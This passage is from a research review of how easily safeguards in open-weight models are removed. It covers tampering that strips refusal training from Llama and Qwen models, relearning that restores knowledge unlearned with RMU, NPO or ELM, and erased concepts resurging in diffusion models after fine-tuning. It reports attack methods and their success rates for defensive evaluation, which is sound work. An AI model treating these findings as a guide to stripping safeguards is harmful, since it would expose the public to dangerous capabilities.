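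In the Llama 3 family, post-trained models were more harmful than base models after tampering. The difference was clear at 1 billion parameters but slight at 3 and 8 billion. Hossain and colleagues think this is because post-training also teaches a model to follow instructions well, and that this skill outlasted the tampering and made the harmful answers better. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama, refusal training had no visible effect on how often the tampered model refused.

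Two model families are too few to establish which pattern is normal. The researchers also don't know the details of Qwen's safety training, so they cannot attribute the difference to any particular method.

### Larger models, and the limits of the test

Hossain and colleagues ran a smaller set of experiments on two larger models, with 30 trials each. After LoRA fine-tuning on harmful examples, Qwen3-32B scored 0.86, compared with 0.81 for Qwen3-8B, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter version. Under the jailbreak-inspired method, Qwen3-32B scored 0.88 and Qwen3-8B scored 0.89. The researchers call these results preliminary, but they show no sign that size alone protects refusal, although the largest open-weight models are far bigger than either model tested here.

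The exact scores also depend on the judge. Under malicious tampering, the average score for Llama-3-8B-Instruct was 0.85 with the first automatic judge and 0.76 with a second. For Qwen3-4B, the average fell from 0.76 to 0.62. The main comparisons between models held with both judges, including the opposite patterns in Llama and Qwen, so the ranking is more reliable than any single score or threshold.

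The experiments test refusal and do not cover models that lack the relevant knowledge. They also measure how bad a model can get but not how quickly, so a safeguard that fails after 20 updates could score the same as one that fails after 900. *TamperTest*, another framework for testing open-weight models, tracks safety and general ability throughout fine-tuning and combines them in a measure called the tamper resistance integral.

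### Does more ability make lost refusal worse?

Even if refusal is equally easy to remove from small and large models, the consequences may differ, because a larger model knows more. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, measured this in Llama 3 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion. They estimated each model's effective dangerous capability as

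E = A × C

where A is accuracy on a test of hazardous knowledge and C is the share of dangerous requests the model complies with. The safety gap is E after the safeguards are gone minus E before.

The biology test was WMDP-Bio, a set of four-choice questions used as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Accuracy rose from about 55% for the smallest Llama model to about 85% for the largest, and removing the safeguards barely changed it. However, most of the original models complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous requests, while the modified ones complied with up to 95%.

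Because A stays the same, the gap is just A multiplied by the rise in C. Suppose compliance goes from 4% to 95% in both the smallest and the largest Llama. The gap is then 0.55 × 0.91 = 0.50 for the small model and 0.85 × 0.91 = 0.77 for the large one. Dombrowski and colleagues found this kind of growth with size in both families. The original models, by contrast, mostly stayed below 0.05 whatever their size, so a developer who tested only those would not see the danger increasing. (Llama-3.3-70B was an exception, since it complied unusually often to begin with.)

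The measure is rough. A model that guessed every answer would still get A = 0.25, which inflates small models' scores and makes the growth with model size look slower than it is. The multiple-choice questions are also harmless, and a model that does well on them may be worse at the open-ended tasks a weapon-maker would need help with. Dombrowski and colleagues accept that their product could therefore overstate the danger.

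Fine-tuning to remove the safeguards also typically lowered quality ratings for answers to ordinary trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, with smaller losses in larger models. A method that edits the weights without any training left quality almost unchanged. Developers therefore can't count on attackers ruining a model when they remove its safeguards.

### What refusal training is still good for

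The main argument for refusal training is that it protects people who don't modify the model. Most people use an open-weight model as published or through a product that someone else has built on it. For them, a model that complies with fewer than 5% of dangerous requests is much safer than one that complies with nearly all of them. The training may prevent harm to a distressed teenager or stop someone from pursuing an impulsive request, even if an expert could remove the safeguard.

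That benefit exists only if the developer has trained the model well. Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 0.64 on StrongREJECT before Hossain and colleagues modified it. A more recent case is Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched in July 2026. UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint assessment by the British and American government institutes that test AI, examined its hacking abilities. According to Forkast, a news site, the model helped with exploit development and offensive operations "without pushback", so an attacker would not need to fine-tune it to get that help.

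Refusal training also makes deliberate misuse slightly harder. Someone who wants a harmful answer has to modify the model or find a copy someone else has modified, and some people will give up at that point. The lower average scores of the post-trained Qwen3 models suggest that safety training can make a successful attack take a few more tries, though software can run those tries unattended.

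## Does unlearned knowledge stay out of a language model?

Refusal training leaves dangerous knowledge in the weights, where anyone who removes the refusals can reach it. Unlearning aims to remove the knowledge itself, so that the model does little harm even if it complies. Dombrowski and colleagues use the formula E = A × C, where A is the model's accuracy on hazardous knowledge and C is the share of dangerous requests it complies with. Refusal training lowers C, while unlearning lowers A. If A stays at 0.25, the score for guessing, E cannot exceed 0.25 even when the model complies with every request.

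This benefit lasts only if A stays low after tampering, and it seldom has in published tests. For nearly every method that left the model useful, a short fine-tuning run restored most of the lost accuracy.

### WMDP-Bio as a measure

Most of these tests use WMDP-Bio. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced it as part of a set of 4,157 four-choice questions that cost more than $200,000 to develop. Publishing questions about the most dangerous material would have spread it, so the experts asked about knowledge that leads up to it, is closely related to it or forms one component of it, and removed anything sensitive.

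To check whether the public questions were a good proxy for hazardous knowledge, the researchers set aside 122 biology questions that were too sensitive to publish. Two models scored about the same on these as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning. A low score on the public questions therefore suggests that a model lacks the knowledge to help an attacker.

The benchmark has changed slightly since Li and colleagues counted 1,520 biology questions. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) reports about 1,270, so scores from different papers may not be exactly comparable. The benchmark remains a standard test, and *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) uses it to compare a new method with RMU and NPO, both described below.

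### How three unlearning methods work

RMU, short for representation misdirection for unlearning, garbles a model's internal activations on dangerous text and tries to leave them alone elsewhere. It needs a forget set, such as research papers on hazardous biology, and a retain set of ordinary text, such as encyclopedia articles. Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, give the method in full. It works like this:

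1. The developer keeps a frozen copy of the original model and chooses one layer to work on.
2. The developer draws a random direction u, which stays fixed throughout training, and a number c that sets how far to push along it.
3. The model reads text from the forget set, and the first part of the loss measures how far its activations at that layer are from the point cu.
4. Both models read text from the retain set, and the second part measures how far apart their activations are.
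5. Training adjusts the weights to make both distances smaller.

In symbols, the loss is

L = mean ‖h(x_F) − cu‖² + α × mean ‖h(x_R) − h₀(x_R)‖²

where x_F and x_R are passages from the forget and retain sets, h is the activation in the model being trained, h₀ is the activation in the frozen copy, and α sets how much weight the retain set gets.

Once the first term is small, every passage from the forget set produces nearly the same activations, so the later layers receive almost no information about the question. Dang and colleagues show that the model's scores for the next word become partly random, which leads to wrong or nonsensical answers. They also found that RMU works less well when applied to middle and late layers, where the activations may already be longer than the target. Their variant, Adaptive RMU, scales the target to the length of the activations and works in most layers.

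Unlearning of this kind can also remove useful knowledge. Li and colleagues tested CUT, a method closely related to RMU. CUT pushes activations in a direction meant to represent a novice's knowledge, and it lowered the WMDP-Bio accuracy of Zephyr-7B, a small open-weight model, from 65.5% to 29.3%. Accuracy on MMLU, a four-choice test of general knowledge, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%, and accuracy on its college biology questions hardly changed. But accuracy on its virology questions fell from 52.4% to 22.9%, which would be a serious loss for a hospital using the model.

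NPO, or negative preference optimization, belongs to a family of methods that make the text in the forget set less probable. The simplest member is gradient ascent, which runs ordinary training in reverse. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, found that gradient ascent keeps pushing hard after the model has stopped producing the text, and soon reduces its output to gibberish. NPO eases off as it succeeds. Let r be the probability the model now gives to an answer in the forget set, divided by the probability the original model gave it. NPO minimises the average of

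(2/β) log(1 + r^β)

where β is a positive constant. The resulting push equals that of gradient ascent multiplied by 2r^β/(1 + r^β). This factor is 1 at the start, when r = 1. With β = 1, it is down to 0.18 by the time the answer is a tenth as probable as before, and it keeps shrinking towards zero. On a benchmark of invented author biographies, NPO was the first method to forget half the data with reasonable results, where earlier methods struggled with a tenth. However, the model had learned those biographies through fine-tuning, which may have made them easier to remove.

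Rohit Gandikota and colleagues introduced ELM (Erasure of Language Memory) in 2024. It uses the model itself as a classifier to estimate how strongly text belongs to the unwanted subject. Training then makes such text less likely through small low-rank changes like those of LoRA, while keeping the model's predictions on other subjects close to the original's. It also trains the model to stay fluent when someone asks about the erased subject, whereas models trained with RMU tend to produce nonsense.

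### How fast the scores come back

Li and colleagues designed their method mainly for closed models, whose weights users cannot reach. It did well against users who could only write prompts. On two test questions, an automated jailbreak search got answers from the original Yi-34B model in under 50 steps, but the unlearned version still gave gibberish after 2,500. But when they fine-tuned an unlearned model on cybersecurity text, its score on the cybersecurity questions recovered. They acknowledged that the method does not prevent relearning in open models.

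Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, measured how long relearning takes. They applied several unlearning methods to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, then retrained each version under five training settings, with three runs of each, until it scored above 0.60 on WMDP-Bio. The table gives the range of averages for the four faster settings.

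| Unlearning method | Score before retraining | Steps to pass 0.60 | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 0.26 | 23–40 | 0.63–0.65 |
| ELM | 0.20 | 20–33 | 0.62–0.67 |
| NPO | 0.28 | 40–66 | 0.61–0.63 |
| None | 0.48 | 10–30 | 0.61–0.65 |

In the slowest setting, the model without unlearning took 93 steps and the ELM model took 120. The RMU and NPO models were still at 0.56 and 0.51 after 510 steps. These results show some resistance, but an attacker who failed with one setting would try another.

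The model without unlearning, shown in the last row of the table, also needed some training to pass 0.60, because it started at 0.48. Compared with that model in the same setting, RMU added 10 to 13 steps, ELM 3 to 10 and NPO 20 to 36. By this measure, unlearning added at most a few dozen steps to the attack, except in the slowest setting.

### Testing unlearning by tampering

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran a wider comparison in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They tested eight unlearning methods on another 8-billion-parameter Llama model, saving eight versions from each method at different stages of training. They added one model published by others and attacked all 65 in 11 ways. Five attacks changed only the prompt, and six changed the model by fine-tuning it, pruning it or disturbing its activations.

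To rate the models before tampering, Che and colleagues used an unlearning score:

S = (fall in WMDP-Bio accuracy − fall in general usefulness) ÷ (original WMDP-Bio accuracy − 0.25)

A score of 1 means the model can only guess on the unlearned subject and has lost nothing else. For RMU, WMDP-Bio accuracy fell by 0.44 and usefulness by 0.06, so S = (0.44 − 0.06) ÷ 0.45 = 0.84. The table shows the best version from three of the methods. Gradient difference combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set.

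| Model | Unlearning score | WMDP-Bio | After the best prompt attack | After the best tampering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| RMU | 0.84 | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.57 |
| ELM | 0.95 | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.71 |
| Gradient difference | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.67 |

ELM had a nearly perfect unlearning score, but tampering restored its accuracy to the level of the original model. RMU scored worse before tampering but regained less accuracy afterward. A developer who compared only the scores from before tampering would therefore have chosen ELM, the method that was less resistant to it.

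All the fine-tuning attacks used 16 updates or fewer. For six of the eight methods, a single update raised WMDP-Bio accuracy by more than 25 percentage points. Only TAR, a method designed to resist tampering, held up well, and its models often did not write fluently.

On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much unlearned knowledge as the best of the five prompt attacks. When the UK AI Security Institute tried its own private prompt attack, fine-tuning still did at least as well on 60 of the 65. Tampering tests can therefore give a cautious estimate of what future jailbreaks might bring out, even in a model whose weights stay private. However, all 65 models came from one Llama model, and others may behave differently.

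### Recovery after harmless training

An attacker may be able to restore unlearned knowledge without using dangerous text. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, retrained unlearned models on general public information about related subjects, after checking that it contained no direct answers to the test questions. They then asked 70 WMDP questions without the answer choices and had GPT-4 rate the replies from 1 to 10. Zephyr-7B scored 5.92 before unlearning. Unlearning with NPO reduced the score to 1, and retraining raised it to 5.08. Unlearning with gradient ascent reduced it to 1.67, and retraining raised it to 5.2.

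The researchers had used LoRA for the unlearning in those runs, and they found that LoRA unlearning was especially easy to reverse. But the result was similar when unlearning could change all the weights. In that experiment, a model unlearned with gradient ascent went from 1.27 to 6.2.

Retraining also restored unlearned knowledge of fiction. Hu and colleagues made a model unlearn the Harry Potter books, then retrained it on excerpts from which they had removed every sentence containing "Hermione" or "Granger". When asked which character campaigns for the rights of house-elves, the model answered "Emily" before retraining and "Hermione Granger" afterward. The knowledge was harder to recover when the unlearning had gone on longer.

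A smaller experiment suggests why. The researchers had a model memorise lists of first names in which "Anthony" and "Mark" appeared together, then unlearn them until it never produced the pair. They then retrained it on lists cut off after "Anthony". The longest retraining brought the pair back in every test if the original lists had repeated it seven times, but the pair never came back if it had appeared only once. Unlearning had made each name less likely but seems to have left the association between them in place, so restoring the first name helped restore the second.

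*Rethinking Benign Relearning* disputes this explanation's implication that the subject of the new training data matters most. In an earlier benchmark, models recovered more knowledge from more closely related text, but they had also been trained for longer on some collections than on others. When the researchers gave every collection the same number of updates, most of the difference disappeared. In their own test, a model had to unlearn the names of invented authors. Training it on questions with the same wording about other authors brought the names back more readily than training it on different questions about the same authors. Rewording the forget set in many ways before unlearning made recovery much weaker.

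Under either account, someone could restore unlearned knowledge by accident. A clinic that fine-tunes an unlearned model on medical text might restore some of the hazardous biology knowledge, either because the subjects overlap or because the sentences look alike. But Hu and colleagues chose their text for its connection to the test questions, so their figures probably overstate the effect of fine-tuning on a typical clinic's notes.

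### Could retraining have taught the material afresh?

A rise in test scores after retraining doesn't prove that the knowledge survived unlearning, because the model may have learned it again during retraining. The results from Rosati and colleagues don't rule this out. The model without unlearning also improved, so it must have learned something, even if only how to handle the questions.

Che and colleagues' results are harder to explain that way. Sixteen updates are very few for learning a field of biology, and the strongest tampering raised the original model's score only from 0.70 to 0.71. But a model without knowledge of the subject might gain more from the same text than one that already had it. To rule this out, the retraining text has to leave out the answers to the test questions.

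The held-out-facts test by Deeb and Roger does this. They retrained each model on four groups of 157 independent facts and tested it on a fifth. To use WMDP in this way, they first removed overlapping questions, since the answer to one might give away another. Their measure was

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model on the fifth group ÷ accuracy of the original model on the fifth group

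with both models retrained on the other four. Because the original model gets the same retraining, any general improvement in answering the questions affects both halves of the fraction. Their figure of at least 88% comes from this comparison, and it applies to unlearning that had cost the model no more than 5% of its accuracy elsewhere.

Deeb and Roger increased the strength of RMU, an unlearning method, until the model's accuracy on material it should have kept fell to 25%. Retraining still recovered much of what the model was supposed to forget.

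The researchers also checked that the test could distinguish knowledge left in the model from knowledge learned during retraining. A model that had never seen a set of random birthdays reached at most 31.2% on the held-out ones after training on the rest, not far above guessing. They then built a model that certainly still contained the birthdays. They taught it the dates by changing only the first half of its layers, then did the unlearning by changing only the second half. Accuracy fell to 35% after unlearning, and retraining on some of the birthdays raised it to 83% on the others. Fresh learning therefore cannot account for most of the recovery in this test, though it may still explain part of the rise in the other tests.

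### Do multiple-choice scores measure usable knowledge?

Choosing the right answer to a multiple-choice question is much easier than explaining how to do something, so a restored WMDP-Bio score may overstate what an attacker has regained. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a model may have memorised key facts without understanding them. Their questions also do not measure whether the model would give timely, useful help to someone planning an attack.

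Multiple-choice tests can also underestimate how much knowledge a model retains after unlearning. The model may give the wrong letter because unlearning has disrupted how it answers questions, even if it retains the fact. ELM's starting score of 0.20 in the Rosati comparison is a possible sign of this. Random guessing would score about 0.25, but a model that kept giving the same letter could score lower.

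Deeb and Roger addressed part of the problem by having models unlearn facts written as plain sentences, then testing the same facts with multiple-choice questions. Accuracy fell, so the unlearning affected more than the wording used in training. Accuracy later recovered, and a regained skill at multiple-choice questions can't fully explain this, because that skill doesn't help a model work out the year of an unconnected event.

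Open-ended answers are a better guide than multiple-choice ones to what an attacker could use. Hu and colleagues' scores show that models unlearned with NPO or gradient ascent could again write relevant replies. But GPT-4's ratings are only a rough substitute for a trial in which people try to use the answers.

RMU was an exception in the same study. A model unlearned with RMU easily recovered its ability to answer multiple-choice questions, but Hu and colleagues could not get it to complete sentences about the unlearned material. RMU's rise from 0.26 to about 0.63 in the Rosati comparison may therefore overstate how much usable knowledge came back. Alternatively, the retraining in Hu and colleagues' study may have been too weak or poorly suited to RMU.

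## Do erased concepts stay out of an image model?

Erased concepts often return when an image generator is later fine-tuned, even on harmless pictures of other things. Researchers have seen this with celebrities and everyday objects. Whether a concept returns depends largely on how the developer erased it. Later fine-tuning has mostly reversed edits that were themselves made by fine-tuning, but an edit that directly recalculates a few matrices has held up well under ordinary fine-tuning, even though it seems to leave the concept in the weights.

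### Erased Stable Diffusion

To make a picture match the prompt, a diffusion model predicts the noise twice at each step, once with the prompt and once without, and exaggerates the difference:

ε̃ = ε(x, t) + α[ε(x, c, t) − ε(x, t)]

Here x is the unfinished picture at step t, c is the prompt, and α is a number greater than 1. Researchers call this guidance.

Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, turned guidance around to make an erasure method, Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD). A frozen copy of the original model, with weights θ*, supplies the training target for the new weights θ:

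ε_θ(x, c, t) ← ε_θ*(x, t) − η[ε_θ*(x, c, t) − ε_θ*(x, t)]

where c is now the name of the unwanted concept and η sets the strength of the push. Suppose that, for one number in the noise, the frozen model predicts 2 without a prompt and 5 with the prompt "French horn". With η = 1, the target is 2 − 3 = −1. If α is 7, guidance used to move the value to 2 + 7 × 3 = 23. After training, it moves the value to 2 − 7 × 3 = −19, away from French horns.

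The method needs only the name of the concept, with no pictures, and the researchers trained each model for 1,000 updates. By comparison, training Stable Diffusion 2.0 on filtered images took 150,000 processor-hours.

ESD comes in two variants. ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers, through which the prompt enters the model, and suits erasing a style that the prompt names. ESD-u changes the other layers and affects images regardless of what the prompt mentions. When the researchers used ESD-u to erase Van Gogh's style, other artists' styles also lost some of their features.

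Later tests contradict the claim by Gandikota and colleagues that the weights were safe to distribute because users could not get around the erasure even with access to them.

### Unified Concept Editing and MACE

Unified Concept Editing (UCE) edits two matrices in each cross-attention layer without any training (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, 2023). These matrices turn a word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it, into keys and values. The keys determine which parts of the picture the word affects, and the values determine what it contributes there.

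The developer lists the concepts to erase, E, and the concepts to preserve, P. For each erased concept c, the developer also picks a replacement c_*, such as "art" for the name of an artist. UCE then finds the matrix W that minimises

Σ over E of ‖Wc − W₀c_*‖² + Σ over P of ‖Wc − W₀c‖²

where W₀ is the original matrix. The first sum makes the artist's name produce the same output as "art", and the second keeps the output for preserved concepts as it was. This is a least-squares problem with an exact solution:

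W = (Σ_E W₀c_*cᵀ + Σ_P W₀ccᵀ)(Σ_E ccᵀ + Σ_P ccᵀ)⁻¹

The inverse in the second bracket exists only if the listed concepts cover every direction in the embedding space. *Empty SPACE* (2026), which builds on UCE, describes an extra term that guarantees that the inverse exists.

For example, suppose each embedding has two numbers and W₀ is the single row (4, 1). The erased concept (1, 0) originally gives 4, and its replacement gives 2. The preserved concept (1, 1) gives 5. The solution is W = (2, 3), which gives the required 2 and 5. But the output for (0, 1), a concept on neither list, changes from 1 to 3. Erasing one concept can therefore disturb others that the developer did not list to preserve.

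The calculation takes less than a minute. Gandikota and colleagues erased up to 100 artists at once with little loss of image quality. When they erased 500, the FID, which measures how much generated images differ statistically from real ones, rose from about 15 to 72.

MACE (mass concept erasure) combines the two approaches. It uses a direct calculation to change how the model treats the words around the concept's name, then trains LoRA matrices to suppress the concept in the image. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025), it can remove up to 100 concepts.

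### Two accounts of erasure

*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani et al., 2025) distinguishes two mechanisms of concept erasure, which correspond roughly to removing an ability and hiding it. Destruction-based removal makes the model unlikely to generate images of the concept. A prompt for a church still guides the model toward churches, but it produces something similar instead. Guidance-based avoidance disrupts how the prompt guides image generation, and may leave the model's knowledge of the concept intact.

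The researchers erased ten objects and three artistic styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then tried several ways of bringing them back without changing the weights. In one test, they searched for an input that would produce the erased concept. In another, the original model did the first tenth of the denoising steps and the edited model did the rest. The table shows how often a classifier recognised the erased concept. The last column shows how often it recognised unrelated concepts, to check whether the erasure had damaged them too.

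| Method | Plain prompt | Searched-for input | Picture begun by original | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 42.7% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 37.8% | 71.3% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 32.5% | 70.4% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 36.5% | 71.7% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 3.2% | 52.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 1.1% | 52.2% |

RECE builds on UCE and repeatedly removes embeddings that could still regenerate the concept. STEREO searches for prompts that defeat the erasure and trains the model against them. Gradient ascent is the same reversed training used on language models.

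All six methods look successful when tested with plain prompts. The other tests show that some methods mostly redirect the prompt. Others do more damage to the concept, but they also harm unrelated concepts. Unlearning in language models showed the same trade-off.

An edit can resist one kind of test and fail another, so Lu and colleagues recommend using several. When the original model ran the first fifth of the steps and an edited model finished the image, the erased concept appeared 21.2% of the time with STEREO and 3.2% with gradient ascent.

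### Resurgence after harmless fine-tuning

None of those tests changed the edited weights. In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when someone fine-tunes the edited model for an innocent purpose. They found that erased concepts can return, an effect they named "concept resurgence" and presented as a previously unrecognised vulnerability.

They applied seven erasure methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4. The tasks included erasing 100 celebrities, the character Iron Man, and three kinds of object (automobiles, ships and birds). They then fine-tuned each model on pictures of the same general type that left out the erased concept. The celebrity task used 250 pictures of ten other celebrities, and the object tasks used pictures of things such as trout, bees and roses. They usually trained for 1,000 steps with LoRA, but fine-tuned all the weights of the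 UCE models. The table shows how often automatic classifiers found the erased concept before and after fine-tuning.

| Method | 100 celebrities | Iron Man | Three objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4% → 95.0% | 0% → 10.0% | 19.2% → 99.0% |
| SDD | 55.6% → 96.5% | 0% → 10.0% | 0% → 35.5% |
| SalUn | 36.3% → 93.9% | 0% → 10.0% | 83.1% → 91.3% |
| Scissorhands | 7.5% → 89.3% | 0% → 13.3% | 39.9% → 99.9% |
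| EraseDiff | 0% → 69.3% | 0% → 36.7% | 0.2% → 99.5% |
| MACE | 4.2% → 39.1% | 10.0% → 26.7% | 4.5% → 3.3% |
| UCE | 0.1% → 0.4% | 0% → 0% | 2.3% → 3.0% |

The first five methods erase by fine-tuning, and some did not work well to begin with. Models edited with SDD still produced recognisable celebrities more than half the time before any further training. EraseDiff removed the celebrities completely by this measure, but harmless fine-tuning brought most of them back.

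These results are good evidence that the concepts were still in the weights, because a model cannot learn one actor's face from pictures of ten other people.

Resurgence needed little data or training. After MACE erased ten celebrities, 20 steps of fine-tuning on 250 pictures brought them back in 12% of cases, and 1,000 steps on 50 pictures brought them back in 16%. More pictures and more steps both increased resurgence. Erasing more concepts at once made resurgence clearly worse for ESD but not for the other six methods.

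Models occasionally drew an erased object that the prompt had not requested. After fine-tuning, one model whose automobile concept had been erased drew an automobile when asked for an airplane. Unrequested erased objects appeared in fewer than 1% of 2,000 prompts for every method, but someone who generates thousands of pictures would probably see one.

### Why did UCE hold up?

Suriyakumar and colleagues suspect that UCE lasts because it maps the name directly to a more general concept, such as "a person". MACE instead changes the surrounding words and adds fine-tuning. They found no resurgence when they fine-tuned UCE models with LoRA.

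The gate example suggests a possible reason. Erasure by fine-tuning may close a gate that many concepts share, so training on other celebrities reopens it for the erased ones too. UCE instead changes how the model handles particular names, and training on harmless pictures of other people does little to reverse those changes.

UCE was much less successful at removing disturbing content such as violence, which no single word identifies. The UCE model still produced such content for 64.9% of the test prompts before fine-tuning and 67.0% afterward. The edit had removed so little that the small increase doesn't show it was durable.

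Suriyakumar and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation based on a simplified, linear diffusion model. Picture the erased concept as a set of directions in the space of weights. If the fine-tuning updates have some component along those directions, training will partly rebuild what the edit removed. In a large model, such overlap is likely even between unrelated subjects. Their proof claims that the part of the gradient in the erased directions is at least

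2√(1 − α) × √γ

where 1 − α grows with the amount of noise and γ measures the overlap. But they define γ as the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix that nearly always has an eigenvalue of zero. The bound then guarantees nothing, and it does not show that any overlap makes resurgence inevitable. The idea remains plausible, and the experiments do not depend on it.

### Personalisation as a test

To test whether erasure is reversible, Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Erased or Dormant?*, personalised edited models, which means they fine-tuned them on a few pictures of one subject or style. Unlike Suriyakumar and colleagues, they trained on pictures of the erased concept.

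Their argument starts from what an erasure method promises. Let X be the set of pictures that show the concept and C the list of prompts that the method targets. Successful erasure means that

p_θ(x in X | c) = 0 for every c in C

This does not cover prompts outside C, or the slightly different weights θ + δ that a user gets after fine-tuning. Liu and Zhang conclude that if a small change to the prompt and weights makes such pictures possible again, the method never removed the concept.

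One experiment covered ten kinds of object in Stable Diffusion 1.4. A classifier recognised the object in 74.9% of the original model's pictures. Erasing the objects with ESD reduced this to 0.5%, and personalisation then raised it to 47.0%. With UCE, the figure fell to 11.2% and then rose to 58.3%. Restoring one object took about four minutes on a single consumer graphics card.

The first half of the argument is sound, because suppressing a concept on a list of prompts does not imply that it has been removed. The experiment is weaker evidence that the concepts survived. Personalisation is designed to teach a model new concepts, so some of the recovery may have been new learning. Liu and Zhang did not run the same training on a model that had never been trained on the objects.

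Their results for artistic styles make this more likely. They measured how closely each picture matched a description of the style. For Rembrandt, the original model scored 0.186, the ESD model 0.044 and the personalised model 0.870. Restoring what the original model could do can't by itself explain a score so far above the original's. The results for objects were also uneven. UCE had left golf balls recognisable in 68.5% of pictures, and personalisation lowered that to 15.0%.

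Someone who has pictures of the erased subject can quickly train the model to produce it again, and even perfect removal would not prevent this. Developers would need a model that resists such training, which hardening methods such as IMMA and GIFT aim to produce.

### SPQR

Alam, Saadi and colleagues (2025), in *SPQR*, built a more recent benchmark for edits that survive harmless fine-tuning. It covers eleven methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and concentrates on harmful content, including violence and illicit activity. The name stands for its four measures:

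- Safety, S = 1 − h/100, where h is a score for harmful output on prompts likely to produce it.
- Prompt adherence, P, which is how well pictures match ordinary prompts, relative to an unedited Stable Diffusion 3.
- Quality, Q, which is based on FID and rescaled so that higher is better.
- Robustness, R = 1/(1 + e^Δ), where Δ is the change in h after fine-tuning.

The overall score is the harmonic mean of the four:

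SPQR = 4 ÷ (1/S + 1/P + 1/Q + 1/R)

A harmonic mean is low if any one part is low, so a method that ruins the pictures scores low even if its safety is excellent. The table ranks the methods after full fine-tuning on about 5,000 captioned photographs of everyday scenes. It also gives average robustness after fine-tuning on captions in Arabic, Spanish, French and Hindi.

| Method | Safety before | Robustness, everyday | Robustness, other languages | SPQR, everyday |
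|---|---|---|---|---|
| RECE | 0.938 | 0.980 | 0.740 | 0.956 |
| UCE | 0.926 | 0.942 | 0.571 | 0.940 |
| ESD | 0.936 | 0.684 | 0.291 | 0.866 |
| SPM | 0.920 | 0.684 | 0.363 | 0.865 |
| MACE | 0.996 | 0.657 | 0.756 | 0.842 |
| SalUn | 0.998 | 0.726 | 0.550 | 0.809 |
| STEREO | 0.992 | 0.383 | 0.340 | 0.689 |
| Scissorhands | 0.996 | 0.477 | 0.464 | 0.575 |
| AdvUnlearn | 0.894 | 0.159 | 0.138 | 0.411 |
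| FMN | 0.884 | 0.149 | 0.259 | 0.392 |
| EraseDiff | 0.988 | 0.726 | 0.502 | 0.166 |

EraseDiff ranks last because its image quality was so poor, scoring 0.050. Safety before fine-tuning was a poor predictor of robustness. STEREO started with a nearly perfect safety score but lost much of its protection, while UCE started lower and kept more.

The robustness figures are hard to interpret in absolute terms. Under the published formula, an unchanged model gets R = 0.5. RECE's 0.980 would then mean that harmful output fell by about 4 points during fine-tuning, and even FMN's low score of 0.149 would mean a rise of less than 2 points. Alam and colleagues advise readers to rely on the ranking, which stayed almost the same when they changed the formula's weights and scaling.

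LoRA weakened most erasure methods less than full fine-tuning did. ESD's robustness was 0.950 with LoRA and 0.684 when training updated the whole denoising network. This seems to conflict with the celebrity experiment, where LoRA reversed ESD almost completely. The results may differ because the two studies erased different concepts and the celebrity experiment used pictures much closer to the erased ones.

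Someone who fine-tunes a model would probably not notice the loss of safety, because image quality improved after fine-tuning for all eleven methods. A user who does check can restore some of the lost safety by applying the original edit again. In a preliminary test, this recovered 86% of the original safety level for RECE, 81% for ESD and 60% for FMN.

UCE and STEREO also show that resisting fine-tuning and resisting adversarial inputs are separate properties. UCE stayed safe through everyday fine-tuning, but Lu and colleagues could find inputs that brought back its erased concepts 71.2% of the time. STEREO did well against such inputs but poorly after fine-tuning. When Alam and colleagues tested the fine-tuned models with prompts written to evade safeguards, UCE's robustness dropped from 0.942 to 0.384.

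### Do the results carry over to newer generators?

Most of this evidence comes from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, whose denoising network is a U-Net, an older design that shrinks the image and then enlarges it. Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX use transformers, the design behind language models, and mix text and image information more thoroughly. An edit confined to the part of the network where text enters might work differently in these newer models.

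Alam and colleagues tested only ESD and UCE on Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX. After everyday fine-tuning, UCE's robustness was 0.850 on Stable Diffusion 3 and 0.910 on FLUX, while ESD's was 0.559 and 0.682. Fine-tuning on other languages lowered the scores to about 0.6 for UCE and 0.3 for ESD, much as it had on the older model. The weakness therefore extends beyond U-Nets, and UCE remained more robust than ESD.

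Results from two methods are weak evidence for a general conclusion, and these tests did not cover celebrities or ordinary objects. Suriyakumar and colleagues repeated their celebrity test on Stable Diffusion 2.1, where the figure for ESD rose from 29.1% to 92.9% and the figure for UCE from 0.2% to 0.4%, but that model is also a U-Net.

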